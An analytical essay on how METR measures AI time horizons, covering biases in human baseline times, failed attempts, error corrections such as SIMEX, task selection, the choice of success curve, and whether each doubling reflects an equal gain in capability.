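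The effect on the growth rate is probably small. Stretching the work by a quarter earns twice as much on an eight-hour task as on a four-hour one, but it also puts twice as large a bonus at risk. The incentive is therefore the same in percentage terms, which suggests that horizons are too long by a roughly constant factor. Tasks that only one person attempted could be an exception, because nobody was competing for the speed bonus. If long tasks more often had a single baseliner, their times may be more inflated than those of shorter tasks.

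### What it costs to time a task

Most of these weaknesses are due to cost. In a comment on abstractapplic's post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), Kwa explained that METR had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable, because good tasks are very expensive to create from scratch. METR had already spent more than $150,000.

For TH1.0, the 2,529 paid hours produced 286 successes, or almost nine hours for each usable completion time on the longer tasks. At $50 to $100 an hour, that is about $440 to $880 before bonuses. The cost rises at least in proportion to task length. If half of all attempts fail, getting three usable times for a 16-hour task takes six attempts and about 96 hours, or twelve working days, from people with scarce skills.

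For many tasks, METR relies on a researcher's estimate of the human time, sometimes made after consulting an expert. The share of tasks with estimated times rose from 12% in TH1.0 to 29% in the data METR has used since, and it is highest among the longest tasks.

The problem is worst in TH2, the task set used in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. METR offered specialists $200 to $350 an hour and obtained formal times for three tasks. At those rates, one attempt at a 200-hour task would cost $40,000 to $70,000 and could fail. The human times for the much longer tasks METR added are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

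TH2's doubling time of about 110 days depends on whether people can estimate the length of a 200-hour task (five working weeks) as accurately as that of an eight-hour task. If the estimates for 200-hour tasks were twice as long as they should be, relative to those for eight-hour tasks, and the models behind the trend had time horizons within that range, the true doubling time would be about 140 days. If the estimates were half as long as they should be, it would be about 91 days. Both values lie inside TH2's published interval.

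### People without context

Baseliners started each task without preparation. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across all the recordings, people spent more than 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. Some also worked on tasks only loosely related to their expertise. Witkin takes this as strong evidence that the human times are too long.

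METR's own programmers fixed issues in their own code 5 to 18 times faster than contractors did, which supports Witkin's argument about the level of the time horizons. But Kwa and colleagues also ran AI models on those issues, and the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict and worse than the programmers' times would predict. This is a good reason to keep timing people who are new to the code, as the models are, though the evidence comes from only a handful of issues.

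Help from AI would instead have shortened the times. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a comparison with another benchmark, points out that METR let the RE-Bench baseliners use language models. Since METR rated all those tasks at eight hours and set the pass mark at what people achieved in about that time, the help probably raised the pass mark rather than shortening the recorded time. Either effect makes the models' horizons shorter than they would be if measured against unaided people.

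The effect on the growth rate is less clear, because two of Witkin's points imply opposite corrections. Witkin argues that specialists would save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, which can hardly get any shorter. If so, METR's scale overstates long tasks more than short ones, and the true doubling time is longer than the measured one. Time spent reading instructions has the opposite effect. Subtracting five minutes from every task halves one recorded at ten minutes but barely changes one recorded at eight hours. The longer task is then 95 times as long as the shorter one instead of 48 times, γ is about −0.15, and true growth over that range is faster than measured.

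Reading time matters a good deal for the models of 2023 and early 2024, whose horizons were a few minutes, but it hardly affects models with horizons of several hours. Witkin's argument about specialists is therefore more important for recent growth. Nobody has measured how large the specialist effect is. To measure it, METR would need specialists' times for both short and long tasks in the same field. A reader who replied to Witkin suggested something similar, that critics should write down how much faster a different group would be and then have someone run the test.

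### Failed attempts

Some of the baseliners whose failures METR leaves out gave up, as *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes, while others submitted a wrong answer or hit an eight-hour limit.

abstractapplic, who wrote one of the HCAST tasks, describes what leaving failures out can hide. Imagine one task that takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours, with every time equally likely, and another that takes anywhere from 1 to 100. If attempts stop at eight hours, the successful times for both tasks are spread evenly between one and eight hours, with an average of 4.5. The true averages are 5.5 and 50.5 hours. Only the success rates, 78% and 7%, reveal the difference, and METR's human times don't use them.

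Kwa's reply is that baseliners often failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the length of the task. METR could instead have used survival analysis, a method from medical statistics for studies that end while some of the patients are still alive. A failure after c hours then counts as evidence that the task takes longer than c. The best-fitting distribution of times is the one that maximises

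L = ∏ f(tᵢ) × ∏ S(cⱼ)

Here f(tᵢ) is the probability density of finishing at tᵢ, the time successful attempt i took, and S(cⱼ) is the probability of needing longer than cⱼ, the time at which failed attempt j ended.

Suppose one person finishes a task in three hours, another finishes in four, and a third stops after eight without finishing. The successful attempts alone average 3.5 hours. If the chance of finishing is the same in every hour, survival analysis estimates the average time to finish as the total hours worked divided by the number of successes, which is 15/2, or 7.5 hours.

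The better estimate depends on why the last person stopped. If they misread the instructions, their eight hours are not evidence of how long the task takes, and 3.5 hours is the fairer estimate. If the problem was too hard for them, even 7.5 hours may be too low, because the method assumes that people who stop would otherwise have finished at the same rate as everyone else. METR would have to classify the failures by cause to choose between the two estimates.

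In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts lengthens the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A 12-hour horizon would become 15 to 18 hours. The correction therefore offsets part of the inflation that Witkin describes. It hardly affects the growth rate, since it changed doubling times by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Baseliners' failures matter much more if models are compared with people's success rates. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes setting a model's horizon at the task length where its success rate matches that of METR's baseliners, with the model more reliable than they are on shorter tasks. By this measure the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

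*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a later discussion, gives a figure equal to more than 800,000 years. But if well-motivated people did about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be only 35.9 minutes by the same measure. The horizon is the point where two curves cross, and because the curves run close together, a small change in one moves that point a long way. The estimated date for reaching human level moves only from early to late 2026. The 1.9-month figure is weak evidence of faster AI progress because it depends on how hard METR's baseliners tried.

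### Random errors, and what they do near the ceiling

Even people who succeed at the same task take very different times. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR measured the spread by treating each recorded time as the task's true length multiplied by a random error:

ln t = ln T + ε, where ε is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.78

METR puts 80% of single attempts between about a third of the true task length and three times it. This range follows from a standard deviation of 0.78 in the natural logarithm of the times, since 80% of values in a normal distribution lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean and e^(1.28 × 0.78) is about 2.7. Averaging the logarithms of n attempts reduces the standard deviation to 0.78/√n, so with three attempts the factor falls from 2.7 to about 1.8.

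To check its estimated lengths, METR looked at tasks that a researcher had estimated before someone completed them. The standard deviation was 1.05, so 80% of estimates fall within a factor of about four of the true length. This check may understate the error in the estimates that matter most, because it covers only tasks that somebody finished, and METR often relies on an estimate because nobody did. abstractapplic distrusts the figures for the task they contributed, since METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version and 10 for the hard one.

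Over a couple of hundred tasks, random errors in the human times mostly cancel out in the middle of the range, and Kwa reports that adding independent errors to these times had minimal effect on the original results. The errors don't cancel out near the ceiling, because the tasks with the longest recorded times have more often been overestimated than underestimated. A strong model that solves such tasks gets credit for more hours than they really take, so its 50% horizon comes out too long. Its 80% horizon tends to come out too short, because hard tasks with too short a recorded time add failures at the easy end.

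METR measured in two ways how much errors in the human times affect the horizons. The simpler way was to cap the times at eight hours. This shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15% and affected older models less. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, which means that those models still succeeded more than half the time on tasks at the cap. METR concludes that gross overestimates of a few long tasks aren't responsible for the long horizons. The cap doesn't correct other errors, such as a two-hour task recorded as six hours.

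The other approach was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR can't remove the errors from its human times, but it can add more and see how the horizons respond. It multiplied the times by further random errors, whose variance was λ times that of the errors already present, and left the single-step tasks unchanged. For each value of λ it made 200 altered data sets, refitted the horizons, and then fitted the curve

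h(λ) = h(0) × e^(kλ)

where h(0) is the horizon on the original data and k measures how strongly the horizon responds. At λ = 1 there is twice as much error variance as before. At λ = −1 there would be none, so the corrected horizon is h(0) × e^(−k).

For Claude Opus 4.6, this correction lowers the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, a cut of 36%. With four different success curves, the corrected figures range from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes. The correction is less certain than this narrow range suggests. No data exist for negative λ, and adding about as much error as the data already contain had effects ranging from no change to a 150% increase in the horizon. METR estimates a reduction of around 30% for the best models, with anything from 0% to 60% possible. It thinks 80% horizons should perhaps be 20% longer.

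For models before Opus 4.5, the correction made no substantial difference to 50% horizons. The errors therefore inflate only the newest models' horizons, which steepens the end of the trend. Between the first GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 139 days. With the SIMEX figure for Opus 4.6, the doubling time is 151 days. The effect on growth since 2023 is modest, but it is another reason to distrust the very rapid growth between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

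### Stronger baseliners on harder tasks

Witkin also criticised METR's intervals for leaving out uncertainty about the human times, which METR's resampling keeps fixed. Witkin expected this missing uncertainty to be enormous. Moss acknowledges that the intervals in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* have the same gap, and attributes it to a lack of raw data on the human attempts.

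ErnestScribbler's reanalysis treated each human time as uncertain, to account for failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and tasks whose times were only estimated. Carrying that uncertainty through to the horizons and doubling times made the intervals around the horizons 14% wider, so Witkin's expectation was wrong for random errors.

Errors that all the human times share shift every horizon. ErnestScribbler puts such an error at a factor of 2.3, which is close to METR's figures, where one standard deviation is a factor of 2.2. At 131 days per doubling, an error of that size would move the whole trend by about five months.

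Witkin also thinks proper confidence intervals are impossible to calculate, partly because the attempts aren't independent. One slow person who attempts four tasks lengthens the times for all four. This is a real problem, but statisticians have standard ways to handle it when they know who made which attempt.

The same information would show whether METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger baseliners, which would have been a sensible way to get them finished. This is the one bias that ErnestScribbler could not test, and in this case γ is negative. Leaving out failures can produce a similar bias, also with a negative γ, even if METR assigned people at random, because only the strongest baseliners succeed on the hardest tasks and have their times counted.

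If γ is −0.1 in the earlier formula, t = c × T^(1+γ), and the records are right for one-hour tasks, then a 16-hour task is recorded as 12.1 hours. This is because the people who timed it took about a quarter less time, relative to its true length, than those who timed the one-hour task. The true doubling time is then 0.9 times the measured one, so TH1.1's 131 days since 2023 would become 118, and the original 212 days would become 191.

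For γ to be −0.1 over the whole range from one minute to sixteen hours, baseliners on the longest tasks would have to be twice as fast as those on the shortest. A twofold difference is most of a standard deviation in METR's error model, and part of that spread must be luck rather than skill, so a much more negative γ over this range seems unlikely. Over a narrower range, such as tasks of more than an hour, a smaller difference in speed would produce the same γ. The bias could also go in the opposite direction if long tasks took baseliners further outside their specialities, as Witkin suspects.

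To test it, analysts need every attempt, including the failures, with an anonymous label for the person who made it. They could then fit

ln tᵢⱼ = aᵢ + sⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where aᵢ is the log length of task i for an average baseliner, sⱼ shows how slow person j is in general, and εᵢⱼ is the remaining error. Because most people attempted several tasks, the tasks overlap enough to separate a hard task from a slow person, at least roughly. If average s falls as a rises, stronger people did time the longer tasks, and the slope of that relationship gives an estimate of γ. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

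If the records are too sparse, a new experiment would be fairly cheap, because nobody needs to repeat the long tasks. METR could ask people who completed 16-hour tasks to do some one-hour tasks that other baseliners have already timed. If γ is −0.1, the people who completed the 16-hour tasks should need about a quarter less time than the other baseliners did. Single attempts vary so much that METR would need about sixty to see a difference of that size clearly. At $100 an hour, that would cost around $6,000, a fraction of the price of one attempt at a 200-hour task.

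## Which tasks were sampled and which curve was fitted

A time horizon would depend on which tasks METR chose and which curve it fitted to the results even if the time humans take on every task were measured perfectly. The choice of curve matters more near the ceiling of the task suite.

### What TH1.1 contains

TH1.1's 228 tasks come from the same three sources as TH1.0's: 157 from HCAST, five from RE-Bench, and the 66 single-step tasks that METR calls SWAA (software atomic actions). The 228 tasks form 79 families of one to 20 similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes.

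SWAA's 66 tasks belong to five families, so under METR's square-root weighting they carry at most about as much weight as 18 unrelated tasks. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR reports that removing the weighting, or leaving SWAA out, changes the estimated horizons of models since GPT-4 by less than 10%.

METR first measured models from 2023 and 2024 on HCAST and RE-Bench alone, and found a doubling time of about six months with very wide error bars. GPT-3 failed all of those tasks, so METR added the easier SWAA tasks to extend the trend back to older models. Its staff wrote the SWAA tasks before running any model on them. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues give a doubling time of 207 days for the whole period since 2019, and 172 days for models since 2023 without SWAA. The difference is within the margin of error, so the long-run trend does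 not come from joining easy tasks to hard ones.

SWAA tasks take at most 30 seconds, though, and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, which leaves a gap between the two collections. GPT-3.5 solved 95% of SWAA tasks and 1% of HCAST tasks, so its horizon lies somewhere in that gap, and the fitted value depends largely on the shape of the curve.

Tasks are also scarce at the lengths that matter for newer models. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counted only 14 tasks in TH1.0 between one and four hours long, where the best models' horizons lay for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was estimated at 59 minutes, even though it solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours. It solved none of the six between two and four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had been cautious about training its models in that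 field. If so, six tasks from other fields would have given a longer horizon.

### Why the intervals span a factor of two either way

To estimate how much the selection of tasks matters, METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way, then recalculates the weights and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons make up the interval.

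For GPT-5 on TH1.1, METR gives a horizon of 214 minutes with an interval of 117 to 480, roughly a factor of two either way. Uncertainty of this size comes from error in the measured success rate. Near the 50% point, METR's curve falls by β/4 for each unit increase in ln t, where t is task length, so an error of δ in the success rate there changes ln h, where h is the horizon, by about 4δ/β.

If the estimate uses 50 unrelated tasks, and the model always passes half of them and always fails the rest, the standard error of its success rate is 0.5/√50, or about 7 percentage points. With the slope of 0.81 calculated earlier for GPT-5, the standard error of ln h is 0.35, so the 95% interval for h runs from half to twice the estimate.

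More attempts at the same tasks would hardly narrow the uncertainty. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, the model either passed every time or failed every time. If the attempts had been independent, the kind of curve METR fits would predict about 60%. METR needs more unrelated tasks, about four times as many to reduce the uncertainty from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.4.

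Much of this error is common to all the models. Kwa and colleagues measured how far each model's success on each task differed from the success predicted from the task's length, and found a correlation of 0.38 between models in these differences. A task that is unusually hard for its length tends to be hard for all of them. An unlucky selection of tasks therefore shifts the level of every horizon but has less effect on the growth rate.

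The bootstrap treats METR's tasks as a random sample from a larger population, but METR did not draw them at random. If its researchers tended to pick long tasks that were unusually easy, every resample would contain the same bias, so the bootstrap would not reveal it.

### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

Time horizons make sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Across TH1.0 as a whole, a straight line relating the models' average success to the logarithm of human time accounts for 83% of the variation between tasks (R² = 0.83). The relationship is weaker within each source, with an R² of 0.27 for SWAA, 0.48 for HCAST and 0.01 for RE-Bench. Critics have argued that the high overall figure mostly reflects differences between the three kinds of test. This matters for recent growth because models since GPT-4 solve nearly all of SWAA.

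Part of the drop is arithmetic. METR rates RE-Bench tasks at eight hours, so length cannot explain why some are harder than others. More generally, for a line with slope b,

R² = b²V / (b²V + s²)

where V is the variance of the logarithm of human time and s² is the variance that length doesn't explain. Halving the spread of the log times divides V by four. With the same slope and the same scatter, an R² of 0.83 would fall to 0.55.

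A reader of shash42's post repeated the regression without SWAA, using only HCAST and RE-Bench, and got an R² of 0.51. The slope hardly changed, with average success falling by 7.6 percentage points for each doubling of task length, compared with 7.2 points with SWAA included. If the relationship between task length and success had come only from differences between SWAA and the other tasks, the line would have been much flatter without SWAA.

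An R² of about one half still leaves large differences between tasks of the same length. Kwa and colleagues took an HCAST task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents, and made it longer by giving the files and folders meaningless names. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question got a report's name slightly wrong, and o1 often searched for that name, found nothing and guessed. The new version didn't name the report, so o1 searched more widely.

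The mix of tasks can affect the growth rate of the time horizon as well as its level. Suppose METR had made its long tasks by adding more of the same work to short ones, such as extra fields in a data conversion. People would need longer, but a model that could do the short version could usually do the long one. The success rate would then fall more slowly with length, and β would be smaller. Since an improvement of δ in the success rate raises ln h by 4δ/β, halving β would double the measured growth in ln h and halve the doubling time.

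### Whether the curve creates the exponential

shash42 also suspected that the logistic curve makes exponential growth almost inevitable. Using only each model's overall HCAST score and a fixed slope of 0.7, shash42 could reproduce METR's trend without knowing which tasks the model had solved.

However, the trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve. In a reply to the post, a METR researcher replaced it with a straight line in log time and still found exponential growth, though some of the fits were very poor. Another reader had used local linear regression, which estimates the success rate at each length from tasks of similar length. That gave a similar trend with wider intervals.

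The METR researcher attributes the exponential growth in the horizon to two factors together. The task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the models' overall scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. METR chose the spread of lengths, but the steady rise in scores is a fact about the models. If the models had solved no new tasks for a year, the trend would have gone flat under any of these curves.

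### Alternatives to METR's curve

A more specific problem is that the logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, which real models occasionally fail. METR tries several alternatives in its March note.

One gives all models the same slope β, so that they differ only in their horizons. Another adds a reliability ceiling by multiplying every predicted success rate by 0.995, which allows for a failure once in 200 attempts on even the easiest task. The Cauchy curve, ½ + arctan(x)/π, has much thicker tails than the logistic and so allows for many more failures on easy tasks. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis and gives a success rate of

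S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. METR also tried non-parametric methods, which do not assume a particular formula. The simplest takes the average success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

METR concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, then the model closest to the ceiling. The 50% horizons from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of about 2. The table shows results from four of these methods, worked back from the figures METR gave after correcting for noise in the human times.

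| Success curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope for each model (METR's) | 12.0 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Logistic, one shared slope | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours |

All four 50% horizons are well inside the bootstrap interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the selection of tasks adds much more uncertainty than the choice of curve.

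METR compared the curves by cross-validation. For every model, it left out each family of tasks in turn, fitted the curve to the others and predicted the results on the missing family. The shared slope gave the best predictions on both of METR's measures of error. Nguyen and Fithian ran a similar test and found that the shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. They then improved on the shared-slope curve by changing how it converts human time into difficulty.

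A separate slope for each model is more flexible, but the data are too sparse to estimate each one well. The shared slope is therefore the better default, and it implies that METR's published 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 is too long. METR's test on held-out tasks is weaker evidence for the shared slope near the ceiling, because most of those tasks were much shorter than eight hours.

### How better results can shorten a horizon

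With a separate slope, a model's 50% horizon can fall even when its results improve. In an example in its note, METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

This happens because unexpected failures weigh heavily in the fit. If a curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of success on an easy task, a single failure multiplies the likelihood of the data by 0.001. A flatter curve that gives a 95% chance multiplies it by 0.05, which is fifty times higher. A few failures on easy tasks are therefore enough to flatten the whole curve, including the part for tasks that take many hours.

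The slope, calculated from the two pairs of horizons, is about 0.6 for the real results and a little under 1 for the altered ones. The two curves cross between five and six hours, where both give a success rate of about 61%. The steeper curve is higher on shorter tasks and lower on longer ones. Both curves fall to 50% after the crossing, so the steeper curve has the shorter 50% horizon.

More long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed would constrain the right-hand side of the curve. TH1.1 has no tasks over 30 hours, and among the models METR tested, only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial drop. Fitting a shared slope across models would also reduce the problem, because one model's failures on easy tasks could then have little effect on the slope.

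### The mistake METR corrected in March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software flattened the curves by accident. It should have chosen the h and β that made the results most likely. Instead it maximised

C × (log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10

The second term is a regularization penalty, often added to keep a fit from following noise too closely. Here it favoured small values of β, and so flatter curves, for every model. METR corrected this by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

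The penalty lengthened the horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones, which made the trend line too steep. A flattened curve still has to match the model's success rate over the lengths where most of the tasks are. A strong model succeeds on most of those tasks, so its curve reaches 50% at longer tasks, and flattening moves that point to even longer ones. A weak model fails most of them, so its 50% point is at shorter tasks, and flattening moves it to even shorter ones.

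The correction shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. The horizon doubled about 7.7 times between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, so removing a third of a doubling lengthens the average doubling time by about 4%. The mistake was far too small to have produced the trend.

### Ord's constant failure rate, and reliability above 50%

METR's curve describes how success falls with length without explaining why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation. As in the earlier calculation with a possible fatal error at each step, one mistake ruins the task, and the model's chance of making it is the same for each minute of human time. Its success rate is then

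S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h works like a radioactive half-life, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. A model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord found that this exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic, with one parameter instead of two.

Under the model, the horizon at any other success rate p is h × ln p/ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about one year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after. At TH2's rate of 3.6 months per doubling, the delays would be about six months and just under two years.

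METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than this predicts. Kwa and colleagues put them at between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizons. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes another model that fits about as well. It treats a task's length like a chess player's strength. In its simplest form, the chance of success is h/(h + t), where h is the 50% horizon and t is the task's length. This is METR's curve with β = 1, and it makes the 80% horizon exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizons were close to that ratio, at 15 minutes for 80% and 59 minutes for 50%.

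In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew his suggestion that AI agents fail at a constant rate, after seeing Weibull curves fitted to METR's data. The failure rate in a Weibull curve is constant when k = 1 and falls over the course of a task when k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37.

The choice makes little difference around 50% but a great deal at high reliability. For a model with a two-hour 50% horizon, the formulas give:

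| Success curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Logistic, β = 0.81 | 22 minutes | 8 minutes | 25 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 18 minutes | 5 minutes | 6 seconds |

The gap between the last two rows depends on the fitted slopes. Ord cites a case where the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one, and the data do not show which is right.

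A falling curve of this kind also does not show that a model becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any logistic curve with β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, if the rate differs between tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and half have one of eight hours. The average success rate is 58% at one hour. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, it would fall to 34% at two hours, but here it falls only to 45%, because nearly all the remaining successes are on tasks with the longer half-life.

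Repeated attempts can help separate the two explanations only if the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption on two open models, using a task whose steps a program could check. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the same first steps when they were asked for twice as many steps.

Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, so an 80% horizon could describe either the average over all tasks of a given length, as METR's does, or a task of typical difficulty. Averaging over easy and hard tasks flattens the curve, so the 80% horizon based on the average is shorter. Zhao reports that the two horizons differ by about a factor of ten in Moss's model.

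### Which choices change the doubling time

A shared slope fixes the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons, so both must grow at the same rate. With separate slopes, their growth rates can differ. Kwa and colleagues found nearly equal doubling times over the long run, 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%. But in the little under a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, METR's 50% horizon doubled 3.6 times (every 96 days), while its 80% horizon doubled only about 2.2 times (about every 156 days). Some of the difference probably comes from the flattened curve for Opus 4.6, so the recent acceleration looks stronger at 50% than it would with a shared slope.

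Weighting the task families differently or leaving out SWAA mainly changes the level of the horizons, and only slightly. An unusually easy or hard selection of tasks can change the level by a factor of two, but it affects the growth rate much less if it is equally easy or hard at every task length. The choice of curve matters most near the ceiling. METR found that reasonable alternatives shorten recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, or 0.6 of a doubling. If older horizons stayed the same, a reduction that large would lengthen the doubling time since GPT-4 by about 9%, and the doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 by about 21%.

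The mix of tasks at each length can have a larger effect. METR says this is the main reason the doubling time since 2023 is a fifth shorter on TH1.1 than on TH1.0.

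## Whether each doubling represents the same gain

METR plots the logarithm of the time horizon, so a rise from 4 to 8 minutes takes up as much of the axis as a rise from 4 to 8 hours. Even if METR measured human completion times perfectly and used the right success curve, those two doublings might not be equal improvements in AI. People who say that AI itself is improving exponentially assume that the two are equal.

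Whether the assumption holds depends on what kind of scale human time provides. An ordinal scale, like a league table, gives only an order. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, every unit is the same size. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful. A claim that growth is speeding up needs at least an interval scale, and a claim that growth is exponential needs a ratio scale.

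### Lewis's objection

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a trustworthy interval scale. A test score has to track whatever the test measures, and that has to track what people care about. Even if both connections are loose, scores can still rank systems by capability. Similarly, a footballer who runs faster is probably a better player, other things being equal, but running 10% faster doesn't make a player 10% better. The size of a gain in score would reflect the size of the gain in capability only if both connections were almost exact.

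Lewis argues that capability isn't proportional to the time horizon, even though hours have a true zero. By METR's corrected figures, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute step between these two versions would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Any quantity that more than doubles grows by more than its previous total, so the example counts against every reading of the horizon as an amount of ability. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, which is much closer to most people's impression of the progress.

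The logarithmic scale also needs a justification, and Lewis offers one in which the exponential growth comes from how long tasks take people. If each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time a person needs by a constant factor, then steady gains in the difficulty a model can handle will produce exponential growth in its horizon. Psychologists do find that human response times vary in roughly this multiplicative way. Lewis also points out that the logarithm of METR's horizon rises almost linearly with the share of tasks a model solves, with the horizon doubling about every six percentage points. The same results can therefore look like steady progress when plotted as the share of tasks solved and like explosive growth when plotted as the horizon.

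The best reply is that human time has a meaning outside the test. METR interprets a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, and such work has a price. Lewis accepts that "twice as long" could reasonably mean "twice as productive", but thinks the link between horizons and economic value is too loose to rely on. A commenter on Lewis's post adds that temperature scales also involve a choice, and that engineers keep the ones that predict what they need to know.

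This reply is enough for some purposes, such as forecasting when AI will manage month-long software tasks. That forecast doesn't require every doubling to be an equal gain in ability, but it does require the trend to continue. If some doublings take much more improvement than others, steady improvement will not produce steady doubling. The test results can show whether some do.

### Item-response theory

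The tool for this is item-response theory, the method from educational testing that Moss applied to METR's results. It gives each student an ability, α, and each question a difficulty, θ, on a common scale. In its simplest form, known as the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

p = σ(α − θ)

where σ is the logistic function from METR's success curve. A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, two units raise it to 88%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%.

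Statisticians estimate the abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that make the observed answers most likely. A question gets a high difficulty if even strong students miss it, and a student gets a high ability for answering questions that most others miss. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary.

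The Rasch model provides an interval scale of a kind, because one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every question, easy or hard. Lewis cautions that the scale measures success at answering such questions, which may not be proportional to anything wider. Lewis's other reservation is that the scale requires every question to have the same discrimination, meaning that each separates strong students from weak ones equally sharply.

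METR's success curve has the same form, with ln h in place of ability and ln t in place of difficulty. However, METR bases difficulty on human time rather than estimating it from the results. It assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time, so that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount.

### A curve that converts time into difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in October 2026 on METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, the newest of them Claude Mythos Preview. Their baseline was the logistic curve with one slope for all models. Their first alternative, Model 1, changes only how human time enters:

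ln(p/(1 − p)) = αⱼ − β f(log₂ t)

Here αⱼ is the ability of AI model j, β is the shared slope, and f converts human time into difficulty. If f is a straight line, this is the baseline. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a smooth curve of joined pieces, and required that it never slope downwards. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) had earlier fitted a separate spline for each AI model, which did not beat the baseline. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because the splines were fitted separately. With one shared curve, the results of all 26 models determine its shape.

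Model 1 still treats all ten-minute tasks as equally hard. Model 2 gives each task a difficulty of its own:

θᵢ = f(log₂ tᵢ) + family effect + task effect

The first term is the typical difficulty of a task of that length. The family effect raises or lowers the difficulty of related tasks together, so a family of unusually hard crosswords doesn't count as many independent deviations from typical difficulty. The task effect covers what is specific to task i. Both effects average zero, and their spread can vary with task length. Another parameter accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at the same task to succeed or fail together.

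Under Model 2, an AI model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, averaged over the range of difficulties that tasks of that length can have.

### The test on unseen tasks

A more flexible curve always fits its own data at least as well as a less flexible one, so Nguyen and Fithian used cross-validation, as METR had, leaving out about a fifth of the 79 task families at a time.

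Nguyen and Fithian scored the predictions in four ways. Two scores evaluate the predicted probabilities. One of these, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the probability and the result, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The other two scores evaluate the horizons directly, by penalising failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer tasks. The score for the 50% horizon penalises both equally, while the score for the 80% horizon penalises the failures four times as heavily. They calculated each score with three ways of weighting large task families, which made 12 measures.

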